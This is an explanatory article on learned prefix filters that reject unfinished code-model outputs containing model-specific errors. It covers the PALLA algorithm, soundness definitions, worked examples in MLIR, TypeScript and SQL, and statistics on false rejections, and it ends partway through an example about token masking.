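# Learned prefix filters for language-model code generation, and how well they transfer between models

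## Why code models produce invalid programs, and the usual remedies

A prefix filter is a small program that reads a language model's unfinished output and rejects it if it already contains a mistake that this particular model often makes. The term comes from *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, a preprint by Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), which also presents an algorithm for learning such filters. The researchers tested the idea on program code, molecules written as text, and summaries that must not leak private data. The need for filters is easiest to see in code, because language models write a lot of it and some of it does not compile.

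### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, short strings that range from a single character to a word or so and belong to a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model takes as input the prompt and everything it has produced so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the draw yields a special end token. The part of the output that exists at any given moment is the prefix. For an output made of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

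P(a₁ … aₙ) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(aₙ | a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

No step in this loop checks the rules of a programming language. As Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Compilation*, the tokens can spell any string, so nothing guarantees in advance that the result will be a valid program. Training on large amounts of code does make the model's probabilities implicitly reflect many of a language's rules. But models can miss complicated rules and learn incomplete ones for less common languages, according to Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*. Sampling can also introduce errors because it occasionally picks an unlikely token. If each token of a 200-token program independently has a 0.5% chance of being a fatal mistake, only about 37% of programs will contain no such mistake (0.995 to the power 200).

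A separate program, which Kim and colleagues call the oracle, checks whether the finished text is legal. For most languages this checker is the compiler, and for database queries it is the database engine. If it rejects the text, it usually returns a message describing the first error. An output is a valid sample if the checker accepts it and an invalid sample otherwise. A valid program can still be wrong. For example, a function that should sort a list may compile but return the list unsorted. Ordinary checkers also expect whole programs. A compiler will reject a half-written function because the closing bracket is missing, so rejection of a prefix is little evidence that the model has gone wrong.

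### An operator that does not exist

Three languages recur in this field. TypeScript is JavaScript with type annotations, which its compiler checks before the program runs. SQL is the standard language for querying relational databases. MLIR, which few people write by hand, is a language that compilers use to represent a program at stages between source code and machine instructions.

LLVM's *The Torch-MLIR Project* describes software that connects PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, to MLIR. Nearly every line of the resulting code applies a named operator to arrays of numbers. *nelli* (2023), a paper on a lightweight front end for MLIR, shows a one-layer neural network in this notation. In that example, `torch.aten.transpose.int` transposes the weight matrix, `torch.aten.mm` multiplies by it, and `torch.aten.add.Tensor` adds the bias.

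When Kim and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B to write functions of this sort, it frequently produced the operator `torch.aten.softmax`. (Qwen2.5-7B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its roughly 7 billion parameters.) The name may have come from PyTorch's softmax function, *torch.nn.functional.softmax*, which rescales a list of numbers so that each lies between 0 and 1 and they sum to 1. Putting `torch.aten.` in front of a real PyTorch name often gives a real MLIR operator, but `torch.aten.softmax` doesn't exist, so the compiler rejects the program. Nothing the model writes afterwards can make the program valid, because the undefined operator is already in the text.

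The model made this mistake often. While Kim and colleagues collected 200 test functions from it, a single filter for `softmax` and two related names, `log_softmax` and `logsumexp`, rejected a prefix 130 times, about a third of all the rejections by that model's filters. Other models made different mistakes. Meta's Llama3.1-8B often inserted the percent sign, which marks the name of a value in MLIR, where the language does not allow it. Qwen2.5-14B, a larger version of the model that made the softmax mistake, tended to give the real operator `torch.aten.addmm` the wrong number of arguments.

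### The usual remedies

The simplest remedy for invalid programs is rejection sampling, which means generating programs until the checker accepts one. This removes the invalid outputs without changing the relative odds of the valid ones. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*: if P(w) is the probability that the model produces a valid program w, then w appears among the accepted programs with probability P(w) divided by the total probability of all valid programs. But rejection sampling can take many attempts. If the checker accepts a share p of the outputs, a valid one takes 1/p attempts on average. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B wrote compiling MLIR 27.5% of the time, which means between three and four attempts per usable function. Parys and colleagues put acceptance below 1% in many structured domains, which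 means more than a hundred attempts. Each attempt also starts afresh, so a model that has just written `torch.aten.softmax` is exactly as likely to write it the next time. The method also needs a checker that can run while the user waits, and one isn't always available.

Grammar-constrained decoding works earlier, during generation. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are well formed. It can require, for instance, that brackets close or that an assignment has a name on its left. Before the software appends a token, it tests whether the prefix plus that token could still be extended into a string the grammar accepts. If not, it sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the others and draws again. Any completed output therefore satisfies the grammar. Modern implementations are fast, and the same grammar can be used with any number of models.

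However, a compiler can reject a program that the language's grammar allows. LLVM's *MLIR Language Reference* gives a grammar that allows any identifier as the name of an operation, and states that "there is no fixed list of operations", because developers can add their own. Under those rules, `torch.aten.softmax` is as well formed as `torch.aten.mm`. An engineer could write the list of Torch operators into a stricter grammar, but would have to revise it whenever the compiler changed. Even that grammar could not check whether an operator receives values of the right type, since that depends on declarations elsewhere in the program.

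The same gap exists in TypeScript. In an example from Mündler and colleagues, `num` holds a number and the model writes `parseInt(num, 10)`. The syntax is valid, but `parseInt` requires a string, so the compiler rejects the program. Across the models they tested, syntax errors made up 6% of TypeScript compilation errors, and failed type checks made up the other 94%. The proportion depends heavily on the model and the set-up. Of 500 TypeScript samples that Kim and colleagues drew from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 260 failed with a single syntax-error code, so enforcing a grammar might have helped that small model a great deal.

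Parys and colleagues note that masking tokens distorts the model's distribution, which rejection sampling does not, and that the output can go on forever, for example by opening one bracket after another. Masking also requires access to the next-token probabilities, which rules out models available only through an interface that returns finished text. Researchers have built versions that enforce types as well as syntax, but they have to re-implement part of each language's compiler to do so.

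A developer can also change the model itself. Fine-tuning continues a model's training so that good outputs become more probable. One form of it, reinforcement learning, can base the reward on whether a program compiles or on its test results. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are powerful but object that they require large amounts of data and computation, as well as a carefully designed reward. The developer must also be able to change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Successful training makes invalid programs rarer, but the model still samples tokens from probabilities, so any given program may be invalid.

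The most common way to use a compiler's output is to have the model write a whole program and, if it fails to compile, add the error message to the prompt and ask for a correction. This works with any model, including those available only through a company's API. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) reports about 75% fewer syntax errors and about 87% fewer undefined references when models had access to a compiler than when they did the same task without one. The benefit depends on how clearly the error message explains what is wrong.

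Compiler feedback comes late, though. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues give the example of a short function in Rust, which forbids changing a value while a reference to it is still in use. The model creates a reference on line 2, changes the value on line 3 and uses the reference on line 4. The function can no longer compile, but the compiler reports the error only after the model has finished at line 8. In a long file, the model may write hundreds more tokens that build on the mistake, and the compiler then returns many errors at once, which makes the repair harder. The correction also doesn't carry over to a new conversation, where the model is as prone to the error as before.

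### Rules fitted to one model

A grammar covers a whole language, and a compiler has to detect every error a programmer could make. Kim and colleagues observe that a given model, in a given domain, makes only a few of those errors, but makes them repeatedly. If so, rules against those few errors may be enough.

Other work supports the first half of this, that errors cluster. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), a study of errors in generated code across several programming languages, found that missing imports accounted for 56.6% of compilation errors in C++. It also counted 2,953 errors involving either ownership and lifetimes or type bounds, all but four of them in Rust. The Rust figure is partly a matter of definition, since most languages have no ownership rules to break. The C++ figure is stronger evidence, because a compiler can reject a C++ program for many reasons, and one reason accounted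 for more than half the errors. But these clusters are by language and would look much the same if every model made identical mistakes, so they don't support the stronger claim that each model has its own pattern of errors.

A prefix filter turns one such cluster into a rule. It is a function that takes a string, the prefix, and returns either reject or carry on. The filter for the softmax error is a few lines of Python that search the text for a line assigning the result of one of the three undefined operators. A second, larger language model proposes the filters from examples of the code model's failures. Kim and colleagues accept a filter that would reject some legal programs, provided the code model almost never writes them. This allows very short filters, but it ties each one to the model whose failures it was based on.

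A learned prefix filter is a runtime guardrail, meaning a check that acts during generation and doesn't change the model's weights. Grammar masking is also a runtime guardrail. Fine-tuning is not, because it changes the weights, and neither is the repair loop, because it runs only after the program is finished. Since a filter leaves the weights unchanged, a developer can remove a harmful one and immediately have the original model back.

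The evidence for the approach comes from five open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama3.1-8B, and Google's Gemma3-12B. These are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and their failure rates don't show how often code from the leading models fails to compile. They suit this research because they fail often enough for researchers to study the failures.

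They also differ enough that filters learned from one model's errors may not work for another. Any model trained on PyTorch code might produce the same plausible name, `torch.aten.softmax`, and then one set of filters could serve many models, as a grammar does. But the most frequent error of Qwen2.5-14B, from the same family, was using the wrong number of arguments, which a filter against that name does not prevent. If this is typical, developers would have to collect failures and learn new filters for every model they use. A borrowed filter could also reject valid code that the first model almost never wrote but the second writes often.

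## When an unfinished program can safely be rejected

Stopping a model partway through a program does no harm if the program would have failed anyway, but nobody knows how the model would have continued. A developer can instead show that every possible continuation fails, or that the continuations this particular model tends to write fail. Kim and colleagues define a standard for each and hold their filters to the second.

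### Dead ends

A prefix is a dead end if the checker rejects every text that begins with it. In TypeScript, `const n: number = "abc"` can still become valid, although it assigns a string to a variable that must hold a number. The model could continue with `.length`, and the line would then assign the number 3. Once the model writes a semicolon after `"abc"`, the prefix is a dead end because no continuation can fix the type error.

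Kim and colleagues define a prefix filter φ as a function that takes a string and returns true or false, where false means that the filter fires. If s·t stands for the string s followed by the string t, the two basic properties are:

- φ is sound if, whenever it fires on s, the checker refuses s·t for every t.
- φ is complete if, whenever the checker refuses s·t for every t, φ fires on s.

A sound filter therefore fires only on dead ends, and a complete one fires on all of them.

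An unsound filter can block a program that would have compiled. An incomplete filter lets the model continue some programs that can't compile, which wastes tokens, but the compiler can still reject them at the end. Kim and colleagues therefore want each filter to be sound but don't require any single filter to be complete. The filter against `torch.aten.softmax` doesn't need to detect a missing bracket, and a filter that detected every error would amount to a compiler for unfinished programs.

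Other papers swap the meanings of these two words. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues call a prefix checker complete if it never rejects a prefix that could still become valid, and sound if it never accepts a dead end. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025) do the same in *ChopChop*, a framework for enforcing rules such as type safety during generation, even though D'Antoni is an author of both that paper and the one on prefix filters. Here the words have the meanings Kim and colleagues give them.

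Soundness is hard to establish because a prefix has infinitely many continuations. One valid completion shows that a prefix should be kept, but no number of failed ones shows that it can safely be rejected. Nagy and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every prefix, even when a checker can judge every finished program. Some prefixes are still easy to judge, and an engineer who knows MLIR can quickly prove that no continuation will fix an undefined operator. But there is no automatic test for whether an arbitrary filter is sound, and a system that learns filters without human help would need one.

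Researchers who build prefix checkers by hand face the same obstacle and have to choose between accepting some dead ends and rejecting some valid programs. The TypeScript checker that Nagy and colleagues built keeps every well-typed program in the subset of the language it covers, but accepts some prefixes that can't be completed into a well-typed program. Mündler and colleagues made the opposite choice. Their search for possible types skips very complex ones, so it may reject a few valid programs, which they expect to be rare in practice. Kim and colleagues turn that expectation into a measurable criterion.

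### Soundness for one model

They call the criterion distributional soundness. It starts from one model, one checker and one collection of prompts, and concerns how often a filter would spoil an output that was going to be valid. If D(p) is the probability of the prompt p, and P(o | p) is the probability that the model answers it with the output o, then the overall probability of o is

P(o) = Σₚ D(p) × P(o | p)

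A filter is distributionally sound within ε if

Σ P(o) < ε

where the sum runs over all valid outputs o that have a prefix on which the filter fires. For a sound filter this sum is zero whatever the model. For an unsound filter it depends on the model, and it may still be tiny. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible outputs, so Kim and colleagues estimate the sum from samples, with 1% as the limit.

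This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. The limit ε is a share of all outputs, including invalid ones. If only a fifth of a model's programs are valid, a false-rejection rate of 1% removes one in twenty of those valid programs. The sum is also an average over prompts. With 200 equally likely prompts, a filter could reject every valid answer to one of them and the sum would be at most 0.5%. Losses from several filters can also add up. Twenty filters that each falsely reject just under 1% of outputs could together falsely reject almost 20%. The actual total will usually be much smaller, because filters overlap and many never reject a valid program.

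The definition also describes the model's behavior without filters. Once filters block its usual mistakes, the model produces other outputs more often, and some of these may be valid programs that were previously too rare to count. Kim and colleagues found that a filter can pass testing on the model's original outputs and still reject these valid programs. They therefore also test each proposed filter on valid solutions from other sources.

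### A filter against blank space

One of the filters that Kim and colleagues obtained for Qwen2.5-1.5B in TypeScript is far from sound in the strict sense. It is a short Python function, and its whole test fits on one line, where `prefix` is the output so far:

```python
return not prefix.strip()
```

The call to `strip()` removes spaces, tabs and line breaks from both ends of the prefix. If nothing remains, the function returns `True`, which means reject in the code, the reverse of the formal definition. The filter therefore stops any output whose first token is blank.

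This is wrong as a rule about TypeScript. The compiler ignores whitespace before a statement, so a prefix containing only a line break could continue into any valid function body.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, it works to reject any output that begins with blank space. The prompt in this task gives the first line of a function, including its parameters and return type, and the model has to write the rest. When Qwen2.5-1.5B began with blank space, it almost always left the function empty, and an empty function that is supposed to return a number doesn't compile. Among the samples used for learning, every output that began with blank space was invalid. A leading line break is harmless in itself, but the filter can use it as an early sign that the model is about to leave the function empty. After the rejection, the model has to start with something else.

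As written, the function also rejects the empty string. Every output begins with the empty string, so under the formal definition this filter would rule out every valid program. This never happens in practice because the software runs the filters only after the model has added a token.

Such a guarantee holds only for the model, prompts and checker it was measured with. Gemma3-12B often puts line breaks before valid solutions, so for that model the same filter rejects good code. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B could make it do the same, and so could a new prompt, such as one whose example solutions start with a blank line. A developer would have to retest the filter after each such change.

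The softmax filter is more robust to a change of model. If it rejects only real dead ends, it is safe for every model, including models that never make the mistake, until someone adds an operator of that name to the compiler. Testing on samples doesn't distinguish these two kinds of filter, because both produce few or no false rejections on the model being tested. To find out which filters are safe for a new model, someone has to check them against the language's rules or test them on that model.

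### When an error becomes visible

A sound filter can't fire before the prefix is a dead end, and some errors produce a dead end much sooner than others.

An unfinished MLIR program that uses an undefined Torch operator can be rejected as soon as the operator's name is complete, because the Torch operators come with the compiler and a program can't add to them. Too many arguments can also be detected early. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues point out that no valid continuation exists once the model has written more arguments than the function takes. Too few arguments can be detected only when the model closes the list.

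An attempt to reassign a constant can take longer to detect. In a program that Nagy and colleagues collected from the model CodeLlama-7B, line 2 declares `divisors` as a constant and line 9 tries to subtract one from it. The model should have declared an ordinary variable on line 2, but until line 9 the program could still have been completed in a way that compiled, so a sound filter has to wait until then. It also has to wait for the character after the equals sign, because `divisors ===` would begin a legal comparison. By that time the model has written a loop that depends on changing `divisors`. Nagy and colleagues, whose software went back only one token after a rejection, found that models typically couldn't recover from such a conflict and at best filled the space with blank lines or comments. Kim and colleagues instead discard the whole attempt, which gives the model another chance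 at line 2.

Unknown names are harder still, because TypeScript and Rust both let a program call a function that it defines further down, so a call to an unknown function may turn out to be valid. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues measured how long this delays detection by feeding 961 faulty Rust files piece by piece to a tool that runs the real compiler on unfinished code. The tool detected the median error 3 lines after the location that the compiler reported when given the whole file. In the slowest quarter of cases the average delay was 99 lines, and about 90% of those errors involved names, methods or functions that the rest of the file might still have defined.

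Distributional soundness helps a great deal with these errors. Kim and colleagues mention that models use the names of Python functions when they write TypeScript. Suppose a model calls Python's `len`. The program could still define a `len` function later, but a model that writes `len` out of habit will hardly ever define it. A filter that rejects the program immediately would therefore be right nearly every time.

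The type rules that Mündler and colleagues enforce require a function to return a value of the declared type on every path through it. A sound filter can't reject a program for a missing return statement until the function's closing brace, because the model could still add the statement before then. By that point, the model has generated nearly all the tokens. The blank-space filter catches one version of this error at the first token because it acts on a prediction.

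Some errors come after the program. Llama3.1-8B often completes a function and then adds an explanation in English. A filter can detect this easily, since an English sentence stops being legal TypeScript within a few words. But rejecting the output at that point discards a function that may have been correct, and the model has to write it again. Kim and colleagues describe this pattern as very inefficient for their method. Cutting the output off at the end of the function would preserve the function.

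### A column that does not exist

Kim and colleagues also describe errors that they think prefix filters may be unable to handle. Llama3.1-8B wrote SQL queries for a database about Formula 1 racing, and it often asked for `results.status`. The table `results` has no column called `status`, though it does have one called `statusId`. The synthesizer, the larger model that proposes filters, suggested one that looks for this pattern in any query that takes data from `results`:

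```
\bresults\.(name|year|round|status)\b
```

The filter failed validation because it would also reject valid queries that use `results.statusId`. Kim and colleagues conclude that some errors are not "soundly prefix-expressible". In their second example, `list.printAll` is a valid operator but `list.print` is not, and the algorithm may be unable to learn a filter against `list.print`.

The examples don't support such a broad conclusion, for a reason Kim and colleagues don't discuss. In a regular expression, `\b` matches the edge of a word, and the end of the text can count as an edge. The pattern works on a finished query because `results.statusId` has no edge after `status`. But an unfinished query may stop at `results.status` only because the model hasn't written `Id` yet. The pattern then matches, and the filter fires one token too early.

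Waiting for the next character solves this. In the table below, the second pattern ends in `\W`, which matches any character except a letter, a digit or an underscore. Unlike `\b`, `\W` matches only if there is a next character.

| The query so far ends in | Can it still become valid? | Pattern ending in `\b` | Pattern ending in `\W` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `results.status` | Yes, with `Id` | Fires | Waits |
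| `results.statusId` | Yes | Does not match, but has already fired if a token ended after `status` | Does not match |
| `results.status =` | Practically never | Fires | Fires |

The synthesizer has already written a filter that waits this way. Its softmax pattern ends in `\s`, so it matches only once a whitespace character follows the operator's name. Torch names can continue after a dot, as `torch.aten.transpose.int` does, so a filter that matched at the last letter of `softmax` could reject a longer, legal name.

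Designers of other prefix checkers have solved the same problem. Nagy and colleagues give the example of a model that must write a sum of odd numbers and has so far produced `1+2`. Their software doesn't reject this, because the 2 may be the start of 221. It does reject a plus sign as the next token, because that would fix the number as 2. Mündler and colleagues accept an unfinished name as long as some known name begins with the same letters. Their rule can catch errors before the name is complete. For example, if no column begins with `ye`, it can already reject `results.ye`. But it requires a full list of the legal names, whereas the waiting pattern requires only the wrong name.

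Waiting therefore removes the limit in both of Kim and colleagues' examples. A filter can't prevent `list.print` from appearing, but it can reject `list.print(`, which is a dead end if no such operator exists. The delay is usually a single token. If a query ends with `results.status`, the filter has no further character to act on, so the database engine has to reject the query. The repaired filter isn't strictly sound either, since an SQL query can define its own temporary table called `results` with a `status` column. A model that answers simple questions about races will almost never do that, so the filter should still pass the test for distributional soundness.

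It is unclear how much this repair would help Llama3.1-8B. Its filters caught fewer than a tenth of its invalid queries, which Kim and colleagues attribute to errors that prefix filters can't catch. If most of those errors resemble `results.status`, the repair could raise that share considerably, but they show only this one rejected filter and don't report testing a version that waits for the end of a name. The algorithm also returns a failed filter to the synthesizer with the reason it failed, but this still produced no usable filter for the `results.status` error. The synthesizer may need an explicit instruction to wait.

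## How filters are learned from a model's failures

A developer could write prefix filters by hand after reading a few hundred failed programs. Kim and colleagues automate this work with an algorithm called PALLA. It takes a code model, a checker and a number of samples to draw, and returns a set of filters written as short Python functions. The synthesizer that writes these functions is GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model.

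### From failed programs to filters

One round of PALLA runs as follows.

1. The code model answers a set of learning prompts, in the first round without any filters.
2. The checker separates the valid samples from the invalid ones and reports an error for each invalid one.
3. PALLA puts invalid samples with the same kind of error into one group.
4. For each group, the synthesizer receives the failures along with some valid samples, and proposes one or more filters.
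5. PALLA tests each proposed filter. To pass, it must fire on failures from its group and almost never on valid programs.
6. If a filter fails the test, PALLA sends it back to the synthesizer with the reason, and the synthesizer writes a new version. PALLA discards the filter if it still fails after a fixed number of attempts.

PALLA groups failures because a rule against one kind of mistake can be much simpler than a rule against all of them. A compiler often reports several errors for one program, and PALLA uses only the first. A TypeScript function with a missing bracket on line 3 and a type error on line 5 therefore usually goes in the missing-bracket group. If a checker doesn't report why a program failed, PALLA can still run with all the failures in a single group.

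Valid samples help the synthesizer distinguish errors from text that also appears in working code. Nearly every function in the MLIR task contains `torch.aten.`, whether or not it compiles, so a synthesizer given only failures might mistake that text for the error. The test in step 5 checks both false rejections and caught errors, because a filter could avoid all false rejections by never firing, or catch every error by blocking every program.

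Kim and colleagues write that they are unfamiliar with molecular chemistry, and present their experiment on molecules as an example of using PALLA without domain expertise. The person running PALLA may not need that expertise, but the checker has to contain the rules of chemistry, and the synthesizer uses what it learned about molecules in training. For a private programming language absent from its training data, the synthesizer would have only the samples to work from.

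The synthesizer works only during learning. Afterwards the code model runs with the finished filters, which need no hardware beyond an ordinary processor.

### The experiments

Kim and colleagues ran PALLA separately for each of the five models, using the developers' instruction-tuned versions. The TypeScript problems come from MultiPL-E, a benchmark of short function-writing tasks in many programming languages, and the SQL questions come from BIRD, a benchmark of questions about real databases.

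| | TypeScript | MLIR | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Complete a function that solves a given problem | Write any Torch function that compiles | Answer a question about a Formula 1 database |
| Checker | TypeScript compiler | `torch-mlir-opt`, the Torch-MLIR compiler | PostgreSQL database engine |
| Learning samples per round | 500 (100 problems, 5 each) | 50 | 130 (26 questions, 5 each) |
| Test samples | 500 (50 other problems, 10 each) | 200 | 400 (40 other questions, 10 each) |
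| Error groups | One for each error code | 8, including undefined operators and wrong numbers of arguments | 7, including missing columns and type errors |
| External valid solutions | 390 | A fixed set of programs | 400 |
| Compared with | No filters | No filters; a grammar | No filters; a grammar |

The comparison includes no TypeScript grammar because the language has no official one, and the unofficial grammars didn't fit the task of completing a function given its first line. The two tasks outside programming were to generate chemically valid, drug-like molecules and to summarize conversations between employees and a personnel department.

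The checkers are designed to decide only whether a program is valid, because filters based on compiler errors can apply to any program in the language. If PALLA also learned from wrong answers, it would produce filters for particular problems, such as one against a common mistake in a sorting exercise.

The three tasks differ in how closely the test resembles the samples used to learn the filters. In TypeScript, the test problems are new, so a filter has to work on functions with a different purpose. The SQL test questions are also new, but they concern the same database of 13 tables, and a filter that rejects references to a missing column would not apply to another database. The MLIR task has no separate test problems, so its test measures whether the filters work on further attempts at the same task.

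Kim and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals for their comparisons by resampling the results 10,000 times. They call a difference significant if its interval excludes zero.

### Reading a learned filter

PALLA learned the filter for `torch.aten.softmax`, the operator that Qwen2.5-7B kept inventing, in the first round. With a shorter function name and the search pattern on its own line, the code is:

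```python
import re

def softmax_filter(text):
    pattern = r'(?m)^\s*%[\w.]+\s*=\s*torch\.aten\.(?:softmax|log_softmax|logsumexp)\s'
    return re.search(pattern, text) is not None
```

The first line loads Python's library for regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The function takes the prefix as `text`. Its last line returns `True` if the pattern matches anywhere in the prefix. As in the blank-space filter, `True` means reject.

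The pattern describes the beginning of one line of MLIR. A typical line appears in a presentation by two developers of the project, Silva and Elangovan (2021), in *Torch-MLIR*. It starts with `%0 = torch.aten.tanh %arg0`, which applies the operator `tanh` to the value `%arg0` and names the result `%0`. The pattern follows the same order:

- `(?m)^` requires the match to start at the beginning of a line, and `\s*` allows any indentation.
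- `%[\w.]+` matches the name of the result, a percent sign followed by letters, digits, underscores or dots.
- `\s*=\s*` matches the equals sign, with or without spaces around it.
- `torch\.aten\.` matches that exact text. The backslashes are there because a plain dot in a regular expression stands for any character.
- `(?:softmax|log_softmax|logsumexp)` matches any one of the three undefined operators.
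- `\s` requires a space or line break after the operator's name.

The closing `\s` prevents a match until the operator's name has ended, because two names can differ by a single character. Silva and Elangovan list both `torch.aten.relu` and `torch.aten.relu_`, where the underscore marks a version that overwrites its input. The start of the pattern also keeps the filter from rejecting a comment that merely mentions `torch.aten.softmax`, because comments in MLIR begin with two slashes.

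The filter still misses some uses of these operators, because MLIR also allows a program to put an operator's name in quotation marks and the pattern doesn't cover quoted names. These misses matter little if Qwen2.5-7B seldom writes operators that way, and the compiler would reject the finished program anyway.

### What later rounds learn

Kim and colleagues ran three rounds for each model and task. In the second and third rounds, the code model generated samples with all earlier filters running, and PALLA learned from the failures that remained.

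Results for Qwen2.5-1.5B show why this helps. Without filters, 260 of its 500 TypeScript learning samples failed with error TS1005. The message for this error is "'{0}' expected", according to a copy of the compiler's message list hosted by the Apache Software Foundation. The compiler replaces {0} with the missing symbol, such as a semicolon. With the filters from the first round, only 7 of 500 samples failed this way, but TS2304 failures rose from 23 to 51. TS2304 means that the program uses a name the compiler can't find. One example is a program that uses a library without declaring it, according to *一般的なエラー*, the common errors page in the Japanese edition of the online handbook TypeScript Deep Dive.

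Most of the rise in TS2304 can be explained by the filters removing the most common failure, TS1005, after which other outputs took its place in roughly their old proportions. The rise therefore doesn't mean that the filters made the model worse at using names. Without filters, 240 samples did not fail with TS1005, and 23 of these (9.6%) failed with TS2304. In the second round, 493 samples did not fail with TS1005. At the same rate, 47 of them would have failed with TS2304, close to the 51 observed. This calculation, which Kim and colleagues don't make, is approximate because the first round also produced filters against other errors.

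The second round therefore gave the synthesizer about twice as many examples of an error the model had been making all along. Without filters, the model would have had to write about 1,100 programs to produce 51 such failures, and more than half of those programs would have been more examples of TS1005.

Kim and colleagues report that the extra examples led to an effective filter, but they describe it inconsistently. Their text describes a second-round filter for TS2304. In their list of the most active filters, the corresponding entry blocks `import` declarations inside a function and fired 543 times in the test, but it appears under the first round and TS1003, "Identifier expected". Neither code clearly matches the mistake, since the message list on Apache's site has a separate code, TS1232, for a misplaced import. The first error code may therefore be only a rough guide to what went wrong,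 and a group can contain several different mistakes.

Most of the filters that trigger most often came from the first round. Later rounds can replace one error with another. For Llama3.1-8B in TypeScript, the mix of errors changed between rounds, but the share of valid programs did not rise. Kim and colleagues don't know whether further rounds would help in such cases or just spread the errors across more types.

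More rounds help little if the model rarely fails. Gemma3-12B produced only 25 invalid TypeScript samples out of 500, too few for PALLA to learn useful filters. Qwen2.5-7B produced 48 invalid SQL queries, but PALLA divided them among seven groups, leaving about seven examples in each. Kim and colleagues attribute the model's poor SQL filters to this shortage. A larger learning set would help in both cases but would take more work to generate and check.

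### Testing a proposed filter

Kim and colleagues apply the 1% limit on false rejections both to valid programs that the code model wrote during learning and to an external set of valid solutions. A filter can reject a partial program even if it would accept the finished one, so a proper test has to run it on every prefix of every valid program.

Because filters change what the model writes, they are also tested on an external set of solutions from another source. Suppose a model often begins a function with an `if` statement and then nearly always fails to return a value. A filter that rejects any function starting with `if` would make almost no false rejections on that model's samples. Once another filter blocks the missing return, the model may begin to write correct functions that start with `if`, and the first filter would reject them. The external set is likely to include such functions,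 so the faulty filter would fail the test before anyone used it.

The external set can expose a bad filter only if its programs contain what the filter rejects. PALLA accepted the blank-space filter for Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the software tested that filter on every prefix, at most three of the 390 TypeScript solutions began with white space. The solutions probably all followed the same layout.

The 390 external TypeScript solutions probably also include solutions to the 50 test problems, since MultiPL-E has 390 TypeScript problems. If so, PALLA would have discarded filters that reject those solutions. This doesn't show the code model any answers, but it may make the filters look slightly safer than they would be on new problems.

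### How much a clean test proves

Kim and colleagues report no margin of error for the 1% limit, but it can be calculated with standard statistics. About 16% of the TypeScript programs that Qwen2.5-1.5B writes without filters compile, so its first 500 learning samples would include about 80 valid programs. If the limit applies to the share of valid programs that a filter rejects, the filter has to accept all 80, because a single false rejection would be 1.25%.

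Even a perfect result on 80 programs leaves a lot of doubt. If a filter would reject a share r of the model's valid programs in the long run, the chance that it rejects none of 80 independent ones is

(1 − r)⁸⁰

This chance is 5% when r is 3.7%. A clean test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the filter rejects less than 3.7% of valid programs. Lowering that bound to 1% would require testing about 300 valid programs with no false rejections. Drug-safety researchers use the same reasoning when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives their shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at 3/n after n patients and no cases.

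The result looks better under the formal definition of distributional soundness, which counts false rejections as a share of all outputs, including invalid ones. No false rejections in 500 outputs gives an upper bound of about 0.6%, which is within the limit. But about 420 of those outputs were invalid programs, which lower the bound only because rejecting them never counts as an error. The 3.7% bound for valid programs is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much good code a filter could reject.

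The MLIR test is weaker on either measure, because each round has only 50 learning samples. A filter with no false rejections in those samples could still falsely reject up to 5.8% of all outputs. Qwen2.5-14B compiled 27.5% of the time without filters, or about 14 valid programs in 50, and a filter that accepts all 14 could still reject up to 19% of valid programs. The external programs therefore have to provide most of the evidence against false rejections in this task. For TypeScript, accepting all 390 external solutions would limit the false rejection rate to 0.8%, but only for programs like those solutions, which may not resemble what the model writes.

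These bounds are also somewhat optimistic. They assume that the valid programs played no part in choosing the filter, but PALLA shows valid samples to the synthesizer and then tests the filter on the same collection. A filter that rejects 2% of valid programs has a one-in-five chance of accepting all 80 valid programs in a test, and PALLA gives the synthesizer several attempts, so bad filters have more chances to pass the test. The model also wrote five samples for each TypeScript problem, and five similar solutions to an easy problem provide less evidence than solutions to five different problems.

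The uncertainty grows when many filters run together. PALLA learned 132 TypeScript filters for Qwen2.5-1.5B and, as described, tests them one at a time. If each filter rejected only 0.1% of valid programs, and no two rejected the same program, the full set would reject 13%. Testing a filter individually would usually miss this, since a filter that rejects 0.1% of valid programs has a 92% chance of accepting 80 out of 80.

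To guarantee a combined rate of 1% by testing each filter separately, a developer would need about 40,000 valid programs. Testing the whole set as if it were one filter would take only about 300 valid programs that PALLA hasn't already used. Qwen2.5-1.5B would have to generate about 1,900 programs without filters to produce 300 valid ones, somewhat more than the 1,500 samples used in its three rounds of learning. If the set rejected too many valid programs, the developer could see which filters had fired, remove those and test the rest on new samples.

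## How filters are applied during generation

The model generates one token at a time, and the surrounding software tests every prefix before continuing. In the loop that Kim and colleagues publish, the software samples a token, appends it and runs all the filters on the result. It then samples the next token unless a filter fires, in which case it discards the whole attempt, records the prefix as banned and starts again from the first token. The loop ends when an attempt reaches the end token without any filter firing.

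When Qwen2.5-7B writes `torch.aten.softmax`, the software could delete the operator's name, keep the lines above it and have the model choose another operator. This looks less wasteful than starting again. Grammar-constrained decoding does something similar when it masks an illegal token and draws a different one, but masking changes which programs the model tends to write.

### Why masking the bad token distorts the output

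Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A it writes X or Y with equal probability, and after B it stops. The three possible outputs are AX (0.3), AY (0.3) and B (0.4). Suppose also that a filter rejects AX. Plain rejection sampling would discard AX whenever it came up, leaving AY and B in their original ratio of 3 to 4, or 43% and 57%.

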